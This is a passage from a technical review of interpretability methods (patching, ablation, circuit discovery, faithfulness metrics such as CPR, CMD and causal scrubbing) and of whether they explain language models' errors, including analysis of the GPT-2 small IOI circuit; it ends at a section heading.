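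Patching can help choose which layers to train. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used path patching, which restricts the copied activations to chosen routes through the network, to select 12 of a model's 36 layers for ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 25% lower than with 12 random layers and 18% lower than with the last 12. Asking which layers most need training makes sense when training helps, as it did here. Adapting all 36 layers lowered perplexity much further, whereas adapting all layers in the typo experiment was disastrous.

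### Answers that change with the wording

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) applied the logit lens, patching and ablation to the same set of failures. The study reworded 677 GSM8K problems by changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral 7B solved the original but failed the reworded version in 45.1% of cases, Llama 3 8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5 7B in 28.8%.

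In all three models, the logit lens showed that the top token began to differ between the two versions about two layers earlier when the answer went wrong than when it didn't. Patching and ablation, applied to 60 failures per model, gave very different results.

| Model | First difference, answer went wrong | First difference, other pairs | Failures that patching restored | Failures that removing one MLP block restored |
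|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 13.0 | Layer 14.7 | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | Layer 9.1 | Layer 11.6 | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 17.2 | Layer 19.5 | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama, "distributed" in Mistral and "entangled" in Qwen. It is odd, though, that no patch could fix any of Qwen's failures when removing a single block could fix half of them.

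The score of 0 out of 60 suggests a fault in the patching procedure. The patches replaced the activations at every position where the two prompts differed, one layer at a time. At the earliest layer, this should turn the reworded prompt almost back into the original, which the model answers correctly, so patching there ought to work nearly every time. One possible cause is that the tokens of "$5" and "5 dollars" didn't line up.

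The check that Labiosa and colleagues used supports this suspicion. Patching every layer restored 90% of failed answers in Llama 3 8B but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in a slightly newer Mistral 7B. The model with "localised" failures is therefore the one on which patching works properly. Labiosa and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the check at 85%, and there a patch at one layer restored 82% of the failures caused by typos. (Random patches restored 20%, so that figure is somewhat inflated.)

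The ablation results may be misleading in the opposite direction. A failure counted as restored if removing any one of about 30 blocks gave the right answer. In Mistral, an average of 0.78 of the 32 MLP blocks, or about 2.4%, did so per failure. If every removal had a 2.4% chance of producing the right answer by luck, about 55% of the failures would count as restored, more than the 35% that Han and colleagues observed. Luck is plausible because an answer that changes when "$5" becomes "5 dollars" was probably a close call. Random disturbances of the same size would have been a useful control.

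They then tried to repair the failures by adding the average difference between original and reworded activations. This fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral, which they take as support for their categories. But with only three models, there is a one in three chance that the model that responds best to patching would also be the easiest to repair, even if the two were unrelated. It is more informative that patching restored 72% in Llama while this repair fixed only 12%. A patch supplies the activations that belong to a particular problem, while the repair adds the same average difference to every problem's activations.

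Han and colleagues also fine-tuned layers 3 to 5 of Llama 3 8B and fixed 11.3% of its failures. Labiosa and colleagues lost accuracy in the same model with adapters on layers 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Even apart from the difference in training, both results can be right, because the 11.3% doesn't account for any correct answers that the fine-tuning broke. It fixed 25 failures, less than 4% of the 677 problems, so accuracy would have fallen if it broke more than 25 correct answers.

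### A feature that responds to "keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences that the model completed correctly and incorrectly. The model completed 239 of 300 sentences correctly, or about 80%. This is far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, because the model's own continuation had to start with the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues only compared the scores of the two names.

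The feature most strongly associated with failure is labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active in 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. This is because the object that one person gives the other is "the keys" in 45 of the sentences, and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those. It failed on only 19 of the 255 sentences with the other seven objects, such as a drink or a book.

This feature alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839. Checking whether the prompt contains the word "keys" would give 0.838. The 100 features most associated with failure reached 0.927, and the raw activations at the same layer reached 0.929. The autoencoder therefore made the signal easier to name but did not improve prediction.

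Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also repeated the analysis with five random sets of prompts, and the feature ranked first in only one of them. This instability matters less because the features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original set, with almost the same effect sizes. The model's behaviour was stable, and it failed on 75 to 93% of the "keys" sentences in every set.

Removing the feature from the residual stream at layer 8 didn't help; the model got two of the 45 "keys" sentences right, down from three. This contradicts the claim that the feature alone causes the failures, but not the finding that it accompanies them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the feature may be a by-product of reading the word, that several features may share the effect, or that the damage may happen before layer 8.

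The model may have failed by continuing "the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car", rather than by confusing the two names. That continuation is common in English, and the scoring would count it as an error. A list of the wrong outputs would show whether this happened.

### Finding a fact and changing it

The best-known disagreement between methods concerns where models store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject's tokens and restoring MLP outputs from a clean run. They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the correct answer with a false one. If the noise test shows where a fact is stored, ROME should work best at the layer the test identifies.

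The noise test's result did not predict editing success. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the noise test's result raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for anything else to explain. ROME's success across so many layers is also the important finding, because it means that an edit can override a fact from a layer where the noise test finds little trace of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. They also tried an editing task that resembled the noise test, in which the edited model had to produce the correct answer from a noisy prompt.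 Even then, the noise test explained only about 3% more of the variation.

I think these findings are compatible, as do Hase and colleagues. The noise test shows which activations carry a fact when the model recalls it, while editing shows where new weights can change what the model recalls. But the result undermines the common practice of using a successful edit to confirm a location. Wang and Veitch's edits at random attention heads did too.

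Location may matter more for deleting a fact than for overriding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal details of invented people while allowing those details to change only certain weights, so they knew where the information was. They then tested methods for making a model forget. In the smaller model, the best existing method removed almost all of the email addresses from the output, but it scored only 0.515 for targeting the right weights, where chance is 0.5. A simple method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915. Models treated with this method also leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details, though for details such as phone numbers it was no more resistant than the best existing method. The researchers chose these weights at random, so the result doesn't show that facts learned in ordinary training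 have such definite locations.

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, gives a mathematical reason why patching and training can disagree. Suppose that patching activations from a fine-tuned model into the original model makes it behave almost like the fine-tuned one. If an adapter near the patched components can imitate the patched model, then

$$\text{adapter's loss} \le \text{fine-tuned model's loss} + K(\delta + \varepsilon).$$

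Here $\delta$ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched and fine-tuned models, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the adapter's outputs and the patched model's, and $K$ depends on how the loss is calculated. Patching can show that $\delta$ is small, but $\varepsilon$ may still be large, because a patch copies in the right activations and an adapter has to compute them. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a poor patching result doesn't prove that an adapter in the same place would fail.

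In Asiaee's experiments with Pythia-410M, patching five components recovered more than 90% of fine-tuning's gains on two sets of questions, measured by the likelihood of the right answers. However, the adapters' performance depended on more than where Asiaee placed them.

### When the methods agree

Even when methods agree on a location, a repair there may not work. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of patients' problems, and the model missed 79 of 144 dangerous cases. A linear probe separated dangerous from harmless cases best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.982. The logit lens showed the largest difference between detected and missed dangers at layer 22. But pushing activations at layer 22 towards those of detected dangers fixed 6 of the 79 misses and broke 6 of the 65 correct detections. A stronger push at layer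 23 fixed 19 misses and broke 4 correct detections.

The probe may have detected the source of a case as well as its danger. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's best layer may therefore have been best partly because writing style is easy to detect there.

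In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues found that the location of the errors was most consistent in Phi-4. The preference for the wrong sign was strongest in the last quarter of the network in 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors. But subtracting the "minus" direction, which had worked on Llama 3.3 70B's integration errors, changed only about 4% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs. They attribute this to the wrong sign's large lead in Phi-4 and to the roughly 15 layers that contribute to it. The last quarter of Phi-4 has only ten layers, so the measure that made its errors look the best localised did not show how widely the computation is spread.

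## Does an account of a model's successes also explain its errors?

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit reproduce most of GPT-2 small's success at choosing the right name, but they do not reproduce most of its errors. When researchers run the circuit on its own, with the rest of the model ablated, on prompts that the whole model gets wrong, it usually gives the right answer.

### How researchers find and score circuits

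The connections in a circuit are called edges. Each one carries a component's output to the input of a later component. A typical search for a circuit goes like this:

1. Collect prompts for a task, and pair each with a similar prompt that has a different answer.
2. For each edge, measure how much the model's output changes when the edge carries its activation from the paired prompt instead.
3. Keep the edges with the largest effects.
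4. Run the model with everything else ablated, and compare its average logit difference with that of the whole model.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so step 2 would take that many runs per prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a shortcut that estimates the effect of changing an edge as

$$(z' - z)\cdot\nabla L,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are its activations on the two prompts, and $\nabla L$ is how steeply the loss changes with the input of the receiving component. This estimate is poor if the loss happens to be flat at the original prompt and steep a little further on. Their own method, EAP-IG, therefore averages the slope at several points between the two prompts.

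Step 4 produces the circuit's faithfulness score:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that, on average, the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the model does, and a score above 1 means that the circuit favours it more strongly. Wang and colleagues used a version without the $\varnothing$ terms and found that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

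### Helping the model or matching it

A circuit that does a task well may still be a poor copy of the model. For example, a negative name mover lowers the right name's score, so leaving it out improves the circuit's answers but makes it less like GPT-2 small. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*, therefore scores methods for finding circuits in two ways. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the scores are

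$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

A method scores well on the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, by finding components that help with the task. It scores well on the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best, by finding every component with a strong influence, including harmful ones.

The difference can be large. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that, in a competition based on the benchmark, the method with the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small scored 2.43 and also had a CMD of 0.03. A single series of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from different circuits, and the circuits that do the task best are evidently poor copies of the model.

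CMD is more useful for studying errors, but it has two weaknesses. It weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with over half of the edges make up half of the score, and those with 10% or fewer make up only a tenth. It also relies on averages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 9 on one prompt and −1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 on both. The averages are equal and $f$ is 1, but on the second prompt the circuit is right and the model is wrong.

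Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, the circuit's logit difference was hundreds of times the model's. These extreme ratios probably occur where the model's own logit difference is close to zero, meaning that its logits for the two names are nearly equal.

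Researchers have often excluded errors from their analyses. In a separate part of the benchmark, which tests whether methods can locate particular concepts inside a model, Mueller and colleagues drop every example the model gets wrong. They mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

### Agreement on successes and on errors

In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as their models. They ran both on the same prompts and recorded which of a fixed set of candidate answers each one scored highest. Correct agreement and error agreement are

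$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y),$$

where $\hat y_C$ is the circuit's choice, $\hat y_M$ is the model's and $y$ is the right answer. To count towards error agreement, a circuit has to give the model's particular wrong answer, since a different wrong answer is also a disagreement.

On IOI the candidates are the two names. The table shows the results with mean ablation.

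| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the output barely changes, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. Here, both methods and EAP-IG were used to find circuits that match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than circuits that give right answers. The prompts included ones that the model gets wrong, yet the circuits failed to reproduce most of its errors. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of the model's edges, failed to reproduce more than half of them.

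An overall agreement rate would hide this almost completely. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit matches the model on about 98,620 of the 99,116 successes and 134 of the 884 errors, or 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always picks the right name would match the model on 99.1% of prompts but on none of the errors.

By the same arithmetic, the circuit makes about 630 mistakes, about 500 of them on prompts that the model gets right. The 134 mistakes it shares with the model aren't a coincidence, because 630 mistakes scattered at random would include only about 6 of the model's. The circuit therefore captures a little of what makes a sentence difficult.

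The results also depend on the ablation method. With resample ablation, this circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%. Choosing between the two names at random would match half the errors and half the successes, so high error agreement means little unless correct agreement is also high.

### Searching with more errors

Circuits match a model's right answers more often than its wrong ones, even on harder tasks where the model makes many errors. In the IOI experiment, a shortage of errors may explain the gap, since only 135 of the 13,000 prompts set aside for finding circuits produced errors. But Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges then matched 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The series of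 circuits that includes it has a CMD of 0.055, which looks close to perfect.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ACDC search on IOI that gave errors half of the total weight. The resulting circuit matched the model on 37.0% of its errors, up from 9.3%, but its match on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts, it would match about 245 more errors and 7,600 fewer correct answers. A search using 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar result.

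### Restoring the missing heads

A better approach was to look for the heads missing from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Zhang and colleagues treated each head's output at a given token position as a separate node, which gave them 3,574 candidates to add to the circuit's 26 nodes. Their search used gradients to shortlist nodes, tested the shortlist exactly, and added the nodes that most increased error agreement. It penalised large additions and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

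The search added 63 nodes to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the 225 prompts the model gets wrong, and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the rest. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer successes, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, although the circuit now explained five times as many errors.

Two controls help to rule out trivial explanations:

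- **Random additions.** Random sets of nodes with a matching structure raised error agreement to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. About a quarter of the improvement may therefore come from adding almost any nodes.
- **A constant bias.** Zhang and colleagues shifted the original circuit's scores towards the repeated name until its correct agreement also fell to 98.93%. This matched only 20.4% of the errors, so the circuit needed more than a general push towards the wrong name.

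The larger circuit also did better on both measures with resample ablation, so the search had not just exploited a quirk of mean ablation.

The random sets are a fairly weak control, however, because they weren't chosen by a search, as the 63 nodes were. Repeating the search with those 63 nodes excluded would help, because if other nodes did just as well, the 63 would not be the location of the missing computation.

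Correct agreement may also fall by more than 0.41 points. On another 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 points, which is more than the search was meant to allow. If error agreement rose by the same amount there, the additions would lose more successes than they gained errors at the model's usual error rate.

### How the wrong name wins

Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small gives a higher probability to "Courtney" than to the correct answer, "Sara". Zhang and colleagues traced two ways the missing heads lead to such errors.

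One involves the object, "bone". Normally, the S-inhibition heads use the second "Courtney" to steer the name movers away from that name. The restored heads bring in information from the object's position, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads' altered output makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When the researchers inserted only this altered output into the original circuit, at the point where it affects the name movers' attention, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly matched errors.

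To test the role of the object, they left the prompt unchanged but replaced what the added heads retrieve from "bone" with what they would retrieve from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. They then repeated the substitution while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, and 68 of the 107 repairs disappeared. Most of the object's effect therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, although 39 repairs didn't depend on changes in their outputs.

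The substitution shows that information about the object contributes to these errors, but not which property of a bone matters. "Snack" might not need a special property to repair them, since the model gets over 99% of IOI sentences right and most objects don't cause errors. The reverse test would insert the information from "bone" into successful "snack" prompts. If the circuit then chose the wrong name, that information would be enough to cause the error.

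Earlier work showed signs that objects matter. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for prompts on which the IOI circuit's output differs most from the model's, and many of the worst involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. GPT-2 small's failures on sentences about "the keys" may be a different problem, because the model could continue those sentences with a word that isn't a name, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' test it had to choose between the two names.

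Mean ablation also helps explain why the original circuit misses these errors. It replaces the omitted heads' outputs with averages over sentences that mention different objects, removing any information those heads would have passed on about a bone in particular.

The other path to the wrong name starts in the first layer, where five of the restored heads change the representation of the correct name. A name mover then retrieves that name less strongly and a negative name mover retrieves it more strongly, and both effects favour the wrong answer. Keys help determine how much attention a position receives. Inserting only the altered keys at the correct name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting those at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, there must be at least 18 errors that either change can cause on its own.

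In both cases, the heads that usually pick the right name also pick the wrong one, because they receive different information. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the circuits for a model's correct and incorrect answers shared all their main edges but differed in how active certain neurons were. One neuron in layer 25 was five times as active for the correct answer, and another was four times as active for the incorrect one. A list of components can't explain such a failure without an account of what makes those neurons more or less active.

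### Are the errors just close calls?

The gap might arise only because errors tend to be close calls, in which the model's two leading answers have nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a success in which the two leading scores were about as close. The table includes a small model that had to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation and got 35% of its prompts wrong.

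| Circuit | Correct agreement, all successes | Correct agreement, matched successes | Error agreement, matched errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Wang and colleagues' | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Python documentation, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B, 2% of edges | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

For Llama on ARC-Challenge, close calls account for the whole gap, because the circuit does no better on matched successes than on errors. On IOI, they account for only a small part. If leaving components out disturbed the scores at random, it would reverse matched successes and matched errors about equally often. Instead, Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps 95% of those successes and 15% of those errors, so it must be biased towards the right name.

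An incomplete circuit will tend to do this on any easy task. Suppose the model's logit difference is the sum of a part that the circuit captures, with average $\mu$, and an omitted part that averages zero. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, then when the model is exactly undecided, the circuit's logit difference averages

$$\mu\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{omitted}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{circuit}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{omitted}}^2}.$$

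With $\mu = 3.5$ and a quarter of the variance in the omitted part, this comes to about 0.9 in favour of the right name. The circuit would get most close calls right simply because the task is usually easy. On a task the model often gets wrong, $\mu$ is nearer to zero and the lean is weaker, which fits the smaller gaps on ARC and the Python task.

The circuit is still an incomplete account of these errors, because the part it omits tipped the model towards the wrong name on those prompts. But low error agreement can result from many small omissions, and doesn't require the model to have a separate mechanism for making mistakes.

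The Python example also shows that a circuit can reproduce errors well. With 14 candidate answers, matching 69% of the model's wrong answers is far better than chance. But a small gap isn't always a good sign. For a hand-built circuit on the same task, switching from mean to resample ablation shrank the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%.

The gap between successes and errors appears in several models, the largest with eight billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues traced errors in detail only in GPT-2 small, starting from one circuit and using one set of additions, so object words may not play a similar role elsewhere.

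### Predicting mistakes from an account of success

An account of how a model succeeds can still predict some of its failures. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small finds the right name by avoiding the one that appears twice, so it should do less well when both names appear twice. They tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

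The errors in the 884 ordinary sentences are harder to predict because the names in them follow the usual pattern. Errors in arithmetic are similarly hard to predict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a circuit for simple sums in Llama 3 8B using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Many of its neurons follow rough rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. According to Nikankin and colleagues, the model gets an answer right when enough of these neurons raise the score of the same number.

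They then compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The failed prompts matched more of the rules on average, so the model wasn't short of relevant neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This is plausibly part of the explanation, though one would expect some loss of support for the right answer in any failure. It also doesn't explain why a particular wrong number won. Adding up the same neurons' support for the wrong number would be a better test of whether the rules explain the mistake.

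### Why matching the errors is not enough

Zhang and colleagues call reproducing a model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. It is necessary because a circuit that outputs "Sara" when the model outputs "Courtney" has left out something that determined the model's answer. This applies to circuits meant to explain the model's behaviour on the whole task. If a researcher claims only to have found components that help the model get the right name, the circuit doesn't need to reproduce the model's errors.

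Matching a model's wrong answer is not enough to explain it, because a circuit can give the same answer for a different reason. On ARC-Challenge, Zhang and colleagues took a circuit for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and added a constant to the score of each answer letter. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on questions the model got wrong, and from 59.3% to 70.3% on questions it got right. The circuit had apparently lost some of the model's preferences for particular letters, but the constants don't show which components produce those preferences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that two very different functions can have the same value at a single input.

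A circuit that matches the model on many inputs may not be a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object was in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. But 98% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was largely a combination of the two. A circuit that reproduces both successes and errors could likewise combine parts that work on different prompts.

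The way researchers run a circuit can also make it look more complete than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections lets the circuit use connections that the search never identified. In the IOI case study, Zhang and colleagues kept entire head outputs at the selected positions and left every MLP block active. MLP blocks outside the list of 89 nodes may therefore help produce the wrong names.

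Tests that change the proposed cause of an error provide evidence that agreement alone can't. If "bone" makes GPT-2 small choose "Courtney", the whole model should choose "Sara" when the sentence mentions a snack instead. Checking this requires no ablation.

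## What does each method assume about a faithful explanation?

Researchers check whether an explanation is faithful indirectly, using tests that a faithful explanation should pass. A direct check would mean comparing the explanation with a readable description of the model's computation, and anyone who already had that description wouldn't need the explanation. The tests differ a good deal in what an explanation must do to pass.

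### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a sensible-sounding explanation might lead a judge to rely on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, although the model reached that prediction in some other way.

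An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. The tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Their guidelines rule out two common ways of testing faithfulness. People shouldn't rate how good an explanation looks, since this measures plausibility. A test also shouldn't depend on the correct answers to the task, because explanations of wrong answers have to meet the same standard as explanations of right ones. The IOI circuit does poorly by that standard, since it usually gives the right name where GPT-2 small gives the wrong one.

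Jacovi and Goldberg also identify assumptions behind existing tests, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this were true, researchers could test an explanation by its predictions alone. But it is false for ordinary programs, since two programs can sort a list in different ways and always produce the same result.

They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to know on which tasks and inputs an explanation is good enough.

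### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues set three requirements for their IOI circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and let $M$ be the whole model.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. The circuit and the model should react alike when both lose the same parts.
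- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so no component is there for nothing.

Completeness matters when a model has redundant components. If a model contains two identical circuits that can each do the task, an explanation containing only one of them is faithful by this definition. But if a researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, nothing remains of the explanation, while the model can still do the task using the other circuit.

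The IOI circuit passed the test of minimality because each component accounted for at least 1% of the model's logit difference under some choice of $K$. It failed the test of completeness because a search for bad cases found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The search could not cover every $K$, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, probably because some of the omitted heads push the model toward the right name and others push it away. A researcher who judged the circuits only by faithfulness would have chosen the less complete explanation.

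### Replacing whatever shouldn't matter

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter test. Suppose a model decides whether either of two numbers is greater than 3, and a researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. If the researcher is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Activations that the researcher considers irrelevant should be interchangeable with those from any input.

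Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements at once. It works backwards from the output and draws each replacement at random from the inputs that the hypothesis allows. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss and "shuffled" means that the labels have been randomly permuted.

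In a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, two partial versions of Redwood Research's explanation scored 88% and 84%, but the full version scored 72%. More specific explanations allow more replacements and so have more chances to fail. For induction, where a model continues "A B … A" with "B", the standard explanation scored 35% in a two-layer model. The researchers raised this to 86% by expanding the explanation to include more routes for information.

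A high score still doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one the model uses. As with circuits, leaving out components that make the right answer less likely can also raise the score. This is a serious weakness for research on failures, because the omitted component may be the one that causes the errors.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented on the post that it was unclear what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

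### Matching the model to an algorithm

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that people can follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Causal Abstraction* with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "True" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, and then whether the two results agree.

In the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "False". In a second input, (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair does match. Copying the result for that pair into the algorithm's run on the first input changes the answer to "True". The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold that result. This is activation patching with a predicted outcome. Interchange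 intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A network passes this test if its output matches what the algorithm predicts after the swap, even if that output is the wrong answer to the first input, as "True" is here. The test therefore also works for an explanation of errors, provided that the proposed algorithm makes those errors too.

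Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a limited case of causal abstraction, since it tests whether a model uses a concept but not how. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that causal abstraction is also limited, because researchers have to choose which matches between algorithm and network to test and may never try the right one. A computer can search for a match instead. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task, inspecting its weights revealed nothing, but a learned rotation of its activations made it match the algorithm. But the more freedom such a search has, the less a match proves, as with the trained edits that worked at random attention heads.

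### When a systematic error is evidence

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can read the property from the activations.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong, and the model then treats the input as if it had the wrong property.

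A researcher can test whether a model uses information by erasing it and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If the erased property is whether a subject is singular, the model should choose less reliably between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" instead, the erasure has probably damaged something else. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave other properties unchanged, though researchers can only check the ones they think of.

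Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

A probe's wrong answer may accurately reflect what the model stored. Suppose a probe that works well on correct counts reads "8" from a failed run on ten "apple"s. The probe may be bad, or the model may have stored an 8. If changing the stored value to 10 corrects the answer, the second explanation is much more likely. The model would then be failing because it uses a wrong count, not because the count is missing or unused.

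*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Despite these objections, the test is still useful for diagnosing errors, because correcting a stored value and checking the answer is informative whatever we call it.

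### One toy model, three methods

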